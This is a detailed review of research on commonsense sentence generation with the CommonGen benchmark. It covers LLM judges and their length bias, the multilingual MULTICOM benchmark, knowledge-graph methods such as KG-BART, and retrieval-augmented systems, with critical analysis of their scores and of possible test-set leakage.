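Length doesn't explain every verdict. For {car, drive, road, water}, one model wrote "The car drives on the road by the water" and lost to the human sentence. GPT-3.5 wrote "I drive my car on the road next to the water" and won, though its sentence is longer and describes nearly the same scene. Some of the judge's choices are probably noise.

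Across the 11 models on the leaderboard, shorter average sentences go with higher win+tie rates, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Mixtral averaged 20 words per sentence and had a win+tie rate of 17.89%, while GPT-3.5 averaged 13 words and had a rate of 49.78%. This doesn't prove a bias toward short sentences, since a model that ignores the request for a short sentence may be worse at the task in other ways. Separating length from plausibility would require shortening the losing sentences without changing the scene, then running the comparison again.

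Zhang and colleagues compared a newer judge, GPT-4o, with people on 50 examples. The two agreed in 81.6% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.648 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The people also had the same instructions as the judge, including the rule about length, so their agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the instructions much as people do, but not that the instructions measure plausibility. Raters' preferences can differ sharply from their judgments of common sense, as the comparison of BOOST with ChatGPT showed.

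### MULTICOM: four languages and two judges

*Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (Martínez-Murillo, Lloret and colleagues, 2025) uses both automatic comparisons and LLM judges in its benchmark, MULTICOM, which has 969 test items each in English, Spanish, Dutch and Valencian (a variety of Catalan). A model receives three words and must write a sensible sentence with them. In half of the experiments, it also receives a few sentences of context.

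Each item includes a sensible target sentence and a deliberately illogical one for the same set of concept words. For {learn, piano, dad}, the target is "My dad encouraged me to learn the piano." In the illogical sentence, dad's piano teaches somebody to dance on the moon. Llama 3.2 wrote these sentences in Spanish, the researchers checked them by hand, and programs translated everything into the other languages.

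Most of the published examples are much less plausible than a dog throwing a frisbee. One, which describes a night of reading without a book, is arguably not illogical, because a person could read a magazine instead.

The researchers tested small open models from five families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma, EuroLLM and Salamandra. They measured how similar each output was to the target and to the illogical sentence. A larger gap between the two suggests a more sensible output. These are the gaps for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 trained to follow instructions, without context:

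| Method of comparison | English | Spanish | Dutch | Valencian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| Embeddings of whole sentences | 0.194 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.093 |
| Grammatical links, compared by spelling | 0.193 | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.139 |
| Grammatical links, compared by meaning | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.136 | 0.087 |

BERTScore barely separates sensible sentences from illogical ones. In English, the outputs scored 0.908 against the sensible sentences and 0.881 against the illogical ones. If the scores barely differ between learning the piano and dancing on the moon, they are unlikely to reveal that a dog and a boy have swapped places in a sentence. The grammatical comparisons, which are based on which words belong together, such as a verb and its subject, separated the sentences better in every language.

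The models did best in English on three of the four measures. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues conclude that the models have more usable common sense in English, which is plausible given how much of their training text is English. They acknowledge that the tools for comparing sentences also work best in English, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.

The two judges were Prometheus 2 and JudgeLM, both open models trained to evaluate other models' answers. Prometheus 2 used a written scale from 1 (illogical or nonsensical) to 5 (excellent common sense). JudgeLM gave scores from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to the same range. Its prompt also contained the target sentence, so it had a reference to judge against.

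The scale for Prometheus 2 assigns a 4 to sentences that make sense but are "slightly awkward or overly simplistic". Under CommonGen-lite's instructions, the judge should prefer the simpler sentence. "A man opens the door" could therefore lose a point for its simplicity in one study and win because of it in the other.

Overall, both judges scored Llama, Qwen and Gemma higher in English than in the other languages, while EuroLLM and Salamandra, whose developers had chosen more varied training text, had more even scores. But on the sentences that people also rated, Prometheus 2 scored Dutch slightly higher than Spanish, while JudgeLM and the human raters ranked Spanish second. JudgeLM also rated Valencian outputs with context as highly as English ones, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that both judges consistently rated Valencian lowest.

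Adding a few sentences of background as context had mixed effects, since it gives a model more information but also more to fit into the scene. The researchers say context tended to help in Valencian and Dutch, but their figures for the Llama model only partly support this. For the version trained to follow instructions, context widened the gap between whole-sentence embeddings from 0.093 to 0.118 in Valencian and narrowed it from 0.040 to 0.016 in Dutch. Gemma often did worse with context.

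People rated 20 items per language, all from the same Llama model without context, and also found English best by a wide margin. Three people rated each item, and at least two of them gave the same score for 75% of items in English and Dutch, 80% in Spanish and 95% in Valencian. Agreement is weaker than these figures suggest, because at least two of three people choosing at random from five scores would match 52% of the time. Catalan speakers rated the Valencian items because the recruitment platform had no Valencian speakers.

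The human ratings thus support English's lead for one small model, but 20 items are too few to show which judge was right about Dutch and Spanish.

### Where current models stand

The CommonGen-lite leaderboard has no models newer than GPT-4's generation. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of software projects, shows that nobody changed the evaluation code after March 21, 2024. Researchers still use the method. *GIFT* (2026), a study of training language models on games, includes CommonGen among its tests of general ability. It uses GPT-4o as the judge and shuffles the order of the two sentences, because judges can favor whichever comes first.

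The most recent scores for a range of models come from Zhang and colleagues, published in 2026. These are their results for models without extra training on the task:

| Model | Win+tie rate | Sentences with all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.2% | 95.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.2% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.9% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.9% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 84.7% |

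Fine-tuning on the team's synthetic data raised all of these win+tie rates, with Gemma 3 27B reaching 53.6%. The low scores before fine-tuning don't show that most of the sentences were nonsense, because the judge favors short sentences, while the prompt printed in the paper specifies a coherent sentence but no length. Zhang and colleagues describe Llama's sentences as wordy. Gemma 3 27B is unlikely to be worse at everyday commonsense than the 12B version, so its lower score probably has more to do with style and missing words.

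Models of this size can still make the old error. In one of four attempts with the frisbee concepts, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote "The dog threw the frisbee and then eagerly waited to catch it." That model dates from 2024, and one example isn't enough to estimate how often the error occurs.

The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published CommonGen results, so their rate of commonsense failures on this task is unknown. It is probably very low for sets like {dog, frisbee, catch, throw}, since these models can do much harder tasks, but that is a guess.

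Running the old leaderboard's test on them wouldn't show how often they write nonsense. When both sentences make sense, a judge has to choose by length, wording or how common the scene is. A model that never writes nonsense and one that does so in one sentence out of fifty could therefore both have a win+tie rate of 60%. Counting failures directly on difficult sets, such as the false relations in CSK-PN, would be more informative.

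### A practical combination of checks

No single score is good enough to find commonsense failures alone, but the checks miss different things:

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search for any form of each concept | Missing concepts | All errors of plausibility |
| Lowest-scoring triple in the O-Score | Unlikely abilities, uses, places and parts | Impossible combinations, wrong order of events, probably many role reversals |
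| LLM judge asked only about plausibility | Potentially any kind of failure | Errors the judge would make itself; it may also reject rare but possible scenes |
| People reading a sample | Any kind of failure, including those the programs miss | Rare failures outside the sample |

The question put to the judge matters more than the choice of judge. The judge should say whether the scene could happen in ordinary life and which words, if any, make no sense. The question shouldn't mention length or style. If the judge compares two sentences, it should see each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order should count as a tie. Human raters should score the sentences before they see the judge's reasons, since *Arguments that Alter Minds* reports that explanations written by language models sway people's judgments of plausibility.

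The judge is also worth testing before use. A test set of role reversals is easy to make by swapping the participants in a hundred sensible sentences and having a person remove the swaps that still make sense. The share of these that the judge marks as implausible is a better guide to its value for this task than its agreement with people on general preferences.

False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve and write less nonsense. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 sentences are nonsense, and that a checker finds 74% of them, as Vera does, and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It will flag about 15 bad sentences and 20 good ones, so more than half of its alarms will be false. A person can read those 35 sentences in a few minutes, so the checker is useful for finding candidates, but using its count as the number of failures would give 35 instead of 20, an overestimate of 75%.

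People should also read a random sample of the sentences that passed every check, because only that can reveal the failures that all the programs miss. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if readers find no failures in 100 sentences, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

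## Adding relations from a knowledge graph

For the concept set {river, fish, net, catch}, GPT-2 wrote "A fish is catching in a net." Liu and colleagues argued that pretrained models write nonsense partly because they have too little information about how concepts relate. In 2020, they built KG-BART, which gives BART facts from ConceptNet that connect the words. KG-BART scored higher than BART, but it is much less clear that the facts were the reason.

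### How KG-BART works

For the fishing example, Liu and colleagues point to two ConceptNet facts, (fish, HasPrerequisite, using net) and (fish, HasSubevent, catch). "Fish" is a verb here, so the facts mean that fishing requires a net and includes catching something. A person who read these facts would understand the scene and add a fisherman. KG-BART converts them into vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of processing them as text.

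A program first finds the ConceptNet node for each concept and builds two graphs. One contains only the given concepts and the relations between them. The other adds neighboring words that could make the sentence richer, such as "clean" for "river". Some concepts have thousands of neighbors, so the program ranks each neighbor n by its similarity to the whole set:

score(n) = cos(n, river) + cos(n, fish) + cos(n, net) + cos(n, catch)

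The cosines compare GloVe vectors, an older kind of word embedding. Adding up the cosines favors words that suit the whole scene. For {ski, skier, mountain}, "snowy" is a better neighbor of "mountain" than "small" or "flat", because it is also close in meaning to "ski" and "skier".

The next step uses TransE, a method that learns a vector for every node and every relation. It adjusts the numbers until, for each triple in the graph, the start plus the relation lands close to the end:

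start + relation ≈ end

In a made-up example with two-number vectors, if "net" is (1, 2) and UsedFor is (3, 1), "catching fish" should be near their sum, (4, 3). KG-BART's vectors have 1,024 numbers each and stay fixed while the rest of the model trains.

Many pairs of concepts have no direct link in ConceptNet. For concepts i and j from the input, Liu and colleagues therefore didn't use TransE's relation vectors. They subtracted one node's vector from the other's:

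r_ij = v_i − v_j

This gives every pair a relation vector but discards the relation's label, so the model can't look up whether a net is UsedFor catching or merely RelatedTo it. The label affects the vector only through its influence on where TransE placed the two nodes.

The encoder, the part of BART that reads the input, then updates each concept's vector using the vectors of the other concepts. This is the graph attention step:

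z_ij = LeakyReLU(W_a [W_q h_i ; W_k h_j ; W_r r_ij])

α_ij = exp(z_ij) ÷ Σ_l exp(z_il)

h′_i = σ(Σ_j α_ij W_v h_j)

- h_i and h_j are the current vectors of concepts i and j. Each combines BART's own vector for the word with its vector from the graph.
- r_ij is the relation vector for the pair.
- W_q, W_k, W_r, W_a and W_v are grids of numbers that the model learns in training. The semicolons join three lists into one, which W_a reduces to a single number.
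- LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones, so z_ij is a raw score for how much concept j matters to concept i.
- α_ij is that score as a share of the total. The index l runs over all the concepts connected to i, so the shares add up to 1.
- σ is a simple function applied to each number, and h′_i is the updated vector of concept i.

Suppose the raw scores for "net" are 2 for "fish", 1 for "catch" and 0 for "river". The shares are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new vector for "net" draws mostly on "fish". KG-BART does this 16 times in parallel with different learned numbers and joins the results. (The paper prints h_i in place of h_j in the last formula. This must be a slip, because the shares add up to 1 and would then have no effect.)

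The decoder, which writes the sentence, uses the larger graph. It updates each concept's vector first from the concept's neighboring words and then from the other concepts. For every word it writes, it attends to both the encoder's output and these vectors.

Before fine-tuning KG-BART on CommonGen, Liu and colleagues pretrained it further on 200,000 random sets of five concepts, such as "student wound treat teach soldier". They hid up to five of the words in each set and trained the model to restore the full list. The model still received the graph vectors of the hidden words.

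### Higher scores and ratings

These are the results from 2020, with version 1.0 of the references:

| Model | BLEU-4 | SPICE | Coverage | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 26.30 | 30.60 | 97.35% | 4.02 |
| T5-large | 28.60 | 31.60 | 95.29% | 3.91 |
| KG-BART | 30.90 | 32.70 | 98.68% | 4.27 |

KG-BART's lead over BART on SPICE is 2.10 points here and 1.63 with version 1.1.

Three people rated the outputs for 100 concept sets. The difference of 0.25 between the scores of KG-BART and BART is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but it doesn't show that KG-BART wrote less nonsense, because the single score also covered fluency, brevity and naturalness. The raters judged naturalness by whether the sentence used "adjunct words", meaning additions such as adjectives, which KG-BART's second graph is partly intended to supply.

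The spread of the ratings also suggests that the improvement was mostly among sentences that were already acceptable. The share of top ratings rose from 42% for BART to 55% for KG-BART. The share of ratings of 1 or 2, which probably include most of the nonsense, fell only from 11% to 8%.

Better evidence for KG-BART comes from question answering. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in which one model writes a sentence for each answer option in CommonsenseQA and a second model uses the sentences to choose an answer. KG-BART's sentences raised the second model's accuracy from 76.22% to 79.31%, more than those of any other model they tried. They thought this was because KG-BART wrote sensible sentences for correct answers and muddled ones for wrong answers. If they were right, KG-BART had learned something about which concepts belong together, though the experiment tests plausibility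 only indirectly.

### Where the gain came from

Liu and colleagues removed parts of KG-BART one at a time and measured the result:

| Version | BLEU-4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full KG-BART | 30.9 | – |
| Same graph vector for every piece of a word | 29.7 | 1.2 |
| Graph in the encoder only | 29.4 | 1.5 |
| Graph vectors simply joined to word vectors, without graph attention | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| No extra pretraining | 27.9 | 3.0 |
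| Ordinary BART | 26.3 | 4.6 |

The extra pretraining matters most. Without it, KG-BART's lead over BART falls from 4.6 points to 1.6. The experiment can't separate the gain from knowledge from the gain from training, because the pretraining also used the graph and may have taught the model to use its facts. KG-BART's graph layers start with random weights, and CommonGen alone may be too small to train them well. On the other hand, practice at restoring lists of concepts might have helped BART without any graph. The losses in the table also add up to 7.3 points, more than the whole gain, so the parts' contributions overlap and can't be divided into fixed shares.

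The KG-BART paper does not test a BART with the same extra pretraining but no graph, or a KG-BART with the graph vectors shuffled among the concepts. These tests would have made it clearer how much the graph's information helps. For the reduced versions of KG-BART, the paper reports only scores based on word sequences shared with the reference sentences, not SPICE scores or human ratings.

Other results suggest that BART could have improved about as much without a graph. The two-step system by Zhao and colleagues, which only reorders the concepts, scored 33.1 on SPICE and 34.1 on BLEU-4, both higher than KG-BART. The plain BART-large that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned for their 2023 study scored 32.3 on SPICE, only 0.4 below KG-BART. If careful fine-tuning explains that score, most of KG-BART's lead came from a weak baseline.

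In *Lexically-constrained Text Generation through Commonsense Knowledge Extraction and Injection*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2020) tried a similar remedy with Microsoft's UniLM and gained almost nothing. They turned ConceptNet links into short phrases such as "football related to sport" and let the model attend to them. UniLM scored 30.2 on SPICE without any links and 29.5 with all the links they found, an average of nine per concept set. A random half of the links gave 30.2, better than either of the team's more careful selections.

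Li and colleagues' best system scored 30.6, but it also chose among four candidate sentences by checking for the required words. This check added 0.6 both times they tried it, enough to explain the whole gain over UniLM. They thought the sentences made more sense than the scores reflected, but they saw improvement "in only a few examples" and didn't have anyone rate the outputs.

Adding related words directly to the input lowered SPICE to 27.7, and the model often used the added words instead of the required ones. For {drill, field, run, team}, the expanded list included "baseball", "sport" and "football".

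Researchers have used shuffled facts as a control on other tasks. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took five systems that add graph facts to a language model and replaced the matching facts with random ones. Across 12 datasets, the random facts worked about as well. On a test of classifying names and other phrases, one of the systems, ERNIE, had an F1 score of 75.33 with matching facts, 75.37 with random ones and 75.07 with pure noise. All three scores were higher than the 73.56 of the underlying model without any additions.

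Fu and colleagues suspect that the facts acted as noise, and that a little noise in training makes a model more robust. Matching facts did help once the team used a smaller, cleaner graph. The team didn't test KG-BART or any task like CommonGen, so we can't tell from their results whether KG-BART used its facts. But the results show why a higher score alone doesn't prove that a model used the facts it was given.

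### A test from 2025

Martínez-Murillo, Moreda and Lloret (2025), in *Exploring the Influence of Relevant Knowledge for Natural Language Generation Interpretability*, report a much larger effect. They had T5-large write sentences for the 993 concept sets in CommonGen's development data, both with and without ConceptNet facts (up to five per concept). In 121 cases, the sentence was wrong without the facts and right with them. For these cases, they manually removed the 659 of 1,635 facts that seemed most useful and had the model write the sentences again.

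| | All facts | Useful facts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, with all concepts | 111 | 8 |
| Sensible, but a concept is missing | 10 | 34 |
| Not sensible, with all concepts | 0 | 25 |
| Not sensible, and a concept is missing | 0 | 54 |

The researchers chose these 121 sets because the facts had seemed to help, so some fall in the number of good sentences was almost certain. The fall from 111 to 8 is therefore weaker evidence that the facts matter than it appears. The researchers also don't report how many sentences the facts made worse, so the overall effect on the 993 sets is unknown.

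Without facts, none of the 121 sets had produced a sensible sentence either. With only the leftover facts, 42 did. About a third of the repairs therefore didn't depend on the useful facts, and any small change to the input might have produced some of them.

Some of the repairs were also slight. For {bike, music, ride}, the researchers marked "A man riding a bike to the music" as wrong and "A man is riding his bike and listening to music" as right, though the first is clumsy but hardly nonsense. The facts supplied for this set, such as that a bike has two wheels, that music is relaxing and that you can find a ride at a carnival, don't connect cycling with listening.

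The test shows more convincingly that wrong facts can do harm. ConceptNet gives all senses of a word one node, and this damaged the output in two examples. For {look, watch, window}, the facts about "watch" concerned clocks and wrists, apart from one link to "look", which the researchers removed. T5 then left out "watch" and wrote "A man is looking at a window." For {fall, ground, jump}, the facts about "fall" described autumn, and T5 wrote "A man is jumping on the ground." Martínez-Murillo and colleagues conclude that a system has to consider the whole concept set when it looks up facts.

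T5-large is years older than current models, which know far more and follow instructions much better, so they probably need supplied facts such as "nets catch fish" less often. This experiment can't show whether they would ignore an irrelevant fact, such as one about wristwatches. A fair test would give one current model the same concept sets with no facts, with matching facts and with facts from another set. People would count the failures without knowing which condition produced each sentence.

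### Missing and vague links

In principle, a graph suits this task well, because it can state the everyday facts that ordinary writers leave out. A person can also read a triple, see that it is wrong and delete it. (KG-BART gives up some of this advantage by turning the triples into vectors.)

In practice, the graph often has little to offer for a particular concept set, because many sets have hardly any direct links. Lin and colleagues sorted the links that do exist in the development and test data by type:

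| Kind of knowledge | Examples of relations | Direct links | Two-step paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | RelatedTo, IsA, Synonym | 74.89% | 69.65% |
| Object properties | UsedFor, CapableOf, PartOf | 9.60% | 44.04% |
| Places | AtLocation, LocatedNear | 9.40% | 39.31% |
| Human behavior | Desires, MotivatedBy | 4.60% | 19.59% |
| Order of events | Subevent, Prerequisite | 1.50% | 24.03% |

The last column adds up to nearly 200%, presumably because each path has two links that can be of different kinds.

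The general links add little. RelatedTo can connect "dog" and "frisbee", but the presence of both words in one concept set already suggests that they are related. Two-step paths include more specific relations, but they can connect concepts that are only loosely related. Li and colleagues found one that connects broccoli to pizza because broccoli is found on a plate and a plate is related to pizza. The same two concepts may also have several relations, and Wang and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a system should pick the one that fits the scene.

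### Who does what to whom

A generated sentence can still reverse roles when the graph has the right facts. The triple (dog, CapableOf, catch) makes it more likely that the dog does the catching, but it doesn't rule out a dog that throws. Nor does the absence of a triple about dogs throwing things, because ConceptNet lacks many true facts. Some relations do indicate a role, such as CapableOf for something that can act and UsedFor for a tool. But they belong to a category that makes up less than a tenth of the direct links, and they describe dogs and nets in general, while a sentence needs roles for one particular scene.

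Given {jump, water, cliff, watch}, KG-BART wrote "The boy jumped off the cliff to watch the water." Each phrase is plausible by itself, but people don't jump off cliffs in order to watch water. Liu and colleagues concluded that their model learns relations between pairs of concepts but does not account for how the resulting phrases fit together.

Wang and colleagues tried to solve this by having a model plan the whole scene before writing. Their planner receives the concepts and generates a small graph in which each action has labelled roles. ARG0 usually marks whoever performs the action and ARG1 whatever it affects. For {owner, chase, dog, ball, throw}, the plan was:

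(chase, ARG0, dog), (chase, ARG1, ball), (throw, ARG0, owner), (throw, ARG1, ball)

From this plan, a second model wrote "A dog chases a ball being thrown by its owner." A T5 model without a plan had the dog chase the ball and throw it at the owner. The planner can also add people the concept set doesn't mention, because the team randomly left some participants out of its training inputs. Without this step, SPICE fell from 33.49 to 28.28 on the team's own split of the CommonGen data.

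On the official test set, with version 1.1 references, the system scored 31.29, compared with 28.38 for the team's ordinary T5-large and 29.63 for KG-BART. The role labels may not account for the whole gain, because the planner also trained on nearly 1.8 million scene graphs from captions, stories and labelled pictures. The benefit was clearest when training examples were scarce. On the team's own split of the data, the system beat the best alternative when trained on 50, 500 or 5,000 CommonGen examples, but not when trained on all of them.

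The source of the scene graphs also mattered. A planner trained only on graphs made from captions led to a SPICE score of 32.16, compared with 27.53 for one trained only on graphs made from stories. A caption about a man throwing a ball for a dog shows who throws and who chases, which a ConceptNet triple rarely does.

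## Adding retrieved sentences and images

A model can receive an existing sentence about a similar scene instead of separate facts. A program searches a text collection for a sentence that contains some of the concepts and gives it to the model together with the concept set. The retrieved sentence shows who does what to whom, which a triple like (dog, CapableOf, catch) doesn't fully specify. It also often includes a person the concept set doesn't mention.

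A retrieved sentence can give a model a plausible scene but also lead it to omit required words. In *An Enhanced Knowledge Injection Model for Commonsense Generation*, Fan, Gong and colleagues (2020) gave BART one retrieved sentence per concept set. For {front, guitar, microphone, sit}, BART alone had written that a "guitar sits in front of a microphone". Given a sentence about a singer who stands in front of an audience and plays the guitar, it wrote "A singer sitting in front of the audiences while playing guitar", which corrects who is sitting but omits the microphone. In the paper's other example, the concepts were {ear, feel, pain, pierce} and the retrieved sentence described a man piercing his hand. The model appropriately replaced the hand with an ear but left out "feel".

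### From a text collection to a finished sentence

Most teams retrieve from descriptions of pictures and videos, since CommonGen's concept sets come from captions. EKI-BART, by Fan and colleagues, searches two sets of video captions (VATEX and ActivityNet), a set of sentence pairs called SNLI, and CommonGen's training sentences. KFCNet, by Li, Gong and colleagues (2021), adds web image captions to a similar mixture, for a total of about 4.1 million sentences. RACo, which Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) described in *Retrieval Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*, searches over 20 million short documents, including facts written by people, training data from 19 commonsense benchmarks, and general statements from the web.

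The next step is to find candidates. The simplest method is to count concepts. RE-T5, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Enhanced Model for Commonsense Generation*, collects every sentence that contains at least two of them. RACo compares meanings instead. One model turns the concept set c into an embedding, another does the same for every sentence s, and the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

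relevance(c, s) = E₁(c) · E₂(s)

This can find a useful sentence that lacks some of the input words. For {dance, kid, room}, the RACo paper gives a sentence about kids dancing on the floor, which doesn't mention a room.

Choosing the candidates with the most concepts favors long, cluttered sentences, so most of the systems also rank or filter the candidates. RE-T5's ranker is a small BERT model that takes the concept set and a candidate together as input and scores the candidate from 0 to 1. In training, the human sentence for the concept set counts as right and a random sentence as wrong. KFCNet's filter is similar, but some of its wrong examples are sentences retrieved for the same concept set, which are harder to reject than random ones.

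In *Metric-guided Distillation*, He, Gong and colleagues (2022) criticized this kind of training for treating all the wrong sentences as equally bad, although a ranker has to find the most useful of them. For their system, DKMR², they sorted the candidates by their BLEU scores against the human training sentences and trained the ranker to reproduce that order. They then used the ranker to train a faster embedding search. But a role reversal barely changes a BLEU score, so the ranker learns how closely a sentence resembles the references, which isn't quite the same as whether it makes sense.

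Finally, the model has to use what it gets. The easiest way is to append the retrieved sentence to the concepts. EKI-BART also adjusts the vector h that BART's encoder produces for each word:

h′ = 2λ × h

The module computes a separate λ between 0 and 1 for each number in the vector, so it can shrink that number almost to zero or nearly double it. An extra training objective favors high values for words that also occur in the target sentence. Fan and colleagues also gave the decoder each word's distance from the nearest concept, because the words around a concept usually describe its role in the scene.

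KFCNet uses contrastive training, which makes the vectors of matching examples more similar and those of other examples less similar:

loss = −log [exp(sim(q, k⁺) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(q, k) ÷ τ)]

Here q is the vector for the current example, k⁺ is its match, and the sum runs over a store of 4,096 examples. The constant τ, set to 0.1, magnifies differences in similarity. The loss is small when q is much closer to its match than to anything else in the store.

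Li and colleagues applied this to both the encoder and the decoder of BART. The encoder's representation of the concepts with a retrieved sentence should resemble its representation of the concepts with the target sentence. The decoder should produce similar results from two different retrieved sentences for the same concepts, so that accidental details of either sentence matter less.

### What each step adds

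The teams added their components one at a time. These are the SPICE scores with version 1.0 of the references:

| System | Components | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| EKI-BART | BART alone | 30.1 |
| | + retrieved sentence | 32.7 |
| | + word weights and positions | 33.4 |
| RE-T5 | T5-base alone | 30.8 |
| | + retrieved sentences, chosen by counting concepts | 33.6 |
| | + extra pretraining | 33.9 |
| | + trained ranker instead of counting | 34.3 |
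| KFCNet | BART alone | 30.6 |
| | + keyword search | 33.0 |
| | + search for all forms of a word | 35.9 |
| | + filter | 38.2 |
| | + contrastive training | 39.2 |

RE-T5 gains 3.5 points over its base model, and 2.8 of them come from sentences retrieved by simple counting. EKI-BART gets 2.6 points of its 3.3-point gain from appending a retrieved sentence. The more elaborate parts of each system add only 0.7 points.

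KFCNet's largest single gain, 2.9 points, comes from letting a search for "throw" also find "threw" and "throwing". Its contrastive training adds about one point. On the development data, the decoder half of that training raised BLEU-4 by two points but left SPICE almost unchanged.

Better ranking matters more for DKMR². Training on the BLEU order raised the result from 42.3 to 43.4 for the ranker and from 39.9 to 42.4 for the faster search. In RACo, replacing keyword search with the trained search raised SPICE from 33.2 to 33.9. Giving the model more documents helped at first and then lowered SPICE, probably because the later ones were less relevant, and Yu and colleagues settled on ten documents.

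The choice of collection can matter more than any of these refinements. EKI-BART scored 33.40 with everyday text and 32.50 with Wikipedia. The gap was much larger for KFCNet, which scored 39.15 with everyday text and 33.11 with Wikipedia, even though its Wikipedia collection had 70 million sentences, about 17 times as many as the everyday one. Encyclopedia articles seldom describe everyday scenes. For sets of five concepts, the best matches from Wikipedia lacked 1.98 concepts on average, compared with 0.80 for those from everyday text.

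SPICE can't show whether retrieval reduces nonsense, and human ratings are scarce. Yu and colleagues had crowd workers rate sentences for 50 development sets, with three workers per sentence. RACo averaged 2.96 for being correct and reasonable, and plain T5 averaged 2.78, apparently out of 3. The difference is statistically significant, but the question also covers whether a sentence fits the given concepts, so part of the gain could come from better coverage.

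Retrieval doesn't always prevent commonsense failures. For {eye, hang, head, shut, squeeze}, BART alone wrote "He squeezes her head shut, then grasps her eyes shut." An early version of DKMR² retrieved two sensible sentences about closing one's eyes but still wrote that someone "squeezes her head shut". With the improved ranker, it wrote "A baby with a blue shirt hangs his head and squeezes his eyes shut." This makes sense, though the baby and the blue shirt come directly from a retrieved sentence.

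### The leaderboard and its unequal comparisons

USC INK Lab keeps an archived leaderboard that scores all these systems with version 1.1 of the references:

| System | Base model | Added knowledge | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | BART-large | None | 28.0 |
| KG-BART | BART-large | ConceptNet relations | 29.6 |
| EKI-BART | BART-large | One retrieved sentence | 29.6 |
| RE-T5 | T5-base | Three retrieved sentences | 31.1 |
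| KFCNet | BART-large | One filtered sentence | 33.9 |
| RACo | T5-large | Ten retrieved documents | 34.0 |
| DKMR² | BART-base | Several ranked sentences | 34.6 |
| People | – | – | 52.4 |

The top four systems all use retrieved text, which is some evidence that sentences work better than graphs. Li and colleagues suggest that models like BART can use ordinary language more easily than structured facts because they learned from it. The evidence is limited, though, because EKI-BART, the simplest of the retrieval systems, only ties with KG-BART, and the later systems also differ from KG-BART in their base models, their extra training and how carefully they were fine-tuned.

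Fine-tuning alone can make a large difference to scores. The leaderboard gives plain T5-base a score of 19.9, which makes RE-T5 look 11 points better than its base model. But the RE-T5 paper's own fine-tuned T5-base scored 30.8 with version 1.0 of the references, compared with the official 22.0. Most of the apparent gain therefore doesn't come from retrieval. Before fine-tuning, RE-T5 was also trained to rebuild 500,000 sentences from the retrieval collections, using each sentence's nouns and verbs. It therefore learned about captions from this training as well as from the sentences it retrieved.

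RACo and KFCNet are practically tied, although RACo's collection is about five times as large. The RACo paper makes RACo's lead look clearer than it is because its row for KFCNet mixes scores from two versions. The SPICE score, 33.11 against RACo's 33.89, is from KFCNet with Wikipedia, while the BLEU-4 score is from a version that used captions.

DKMR² ranked first using the smaller BART-base. This is good evidence that choosing the right sentences can make up for a weaker generator, at least on this benchmark.

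### When the search finds the answer

A more serious objection to the whole comparison is that a system might simply find the caption behind a test item and reword it. Lin and colleagues took CommonGen's concept sets from six caption collections: Flickr30k, MSCOCO, Conceptual Captions, LSMDC, ActivityNet and VATEX. For every test concept set, at least one of these captions should therefore contain all the concepts. All five retrieval systems search text from VATEX and ActivityNet, and KFCNet and DKMR² also search Conceptual Captions. SNLI adds to the overlap because its creators started from Flickr30k captions.

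In one of RE-T5's published examples, the concepts are {trailer, shirt, side, sit, road}, and plain T5 wrote "A man sits on the side of a trailer and a shirt." The top retrieved sentence describes two guys in red shirts who sit by the side of the road behind an open trailer. It already combines all five concepts in a sensible scene, leaving no commonsense problem to solve. RE-T5 then wrote about a man in a white shirt who "sits on the side of a trailer on the road", which is arguably less natural than the retrieved sentence.

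The teams took different precautions:

| System | What the team removed from its collection |
|---|---|
| EKI-BART | No removal mentioned; CommonGen's training sentences are included |
| RE-T5 | All of CommonGen's target sentences |
| KFCNet | Only very short and very long sentences |
| RACo | The correct outputs, once training is over |
| DKMR² | All sentences that appear in CommonGen |

Even the strictest of these rules probably misses the captions that matter most. Crowd workers wrote new reference sentences for the test sets, so the original captions for those sets aren't in CommonGen's test data, and removing CommonGen's sentences would usually leave them in the collection. These captions show a plausible way to combine the concepts, even though they aren't the reference sentences.

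In KFCNet's everyday collection, the best retrieved sentences lacked an average of 0.56 concepts for sets of four and 0.80 for sets of five. If these are averages per sentence, at least 44% of the matches for four concepts and 20% of those for five contained every concept, since an incomplete match lacks at least one.

Only 49% of the sentences retrieved for EKI-BART's training data contained three or more concepts, so at most 49% can have been complete. On the 1,497 test cases, EKI-BART's output was complete in over 300 more cases than the retrieved sentences were. Many items therefore still required some composition.

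Copying the retrieved sentence unchanged also works surprisingly well. In the RE-T5 experiments, this scored 29.6 on SPICE, only 1.2 points below plain T5-base. In the EKI-BART experiments, copied sentences beat BART on BLEU-4, 26.4 to 24.9.

Some scores also call for caution because they differ strangely between the two versions of the references. DKMR² has a BLEU-4 score of 64.2 with version 1.0, far above the 44.9 for people, but only 44.3 with version 1.1. KFCNet falls from 51.5 to 43.6. The fifth reference in version 1.1 should raise BLEU-4, as it did for T5-large. The same outputs could hardly lose 20 points, so either the outputs or the older references must have differed between the two evaluations. Neither paper explains the fall in its main text. The version 1.1 scores are safer because the benchmark's team computed them with references that weren't public. By those scores, KFCNet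 is 5.9 points better than BART, not 8.6.

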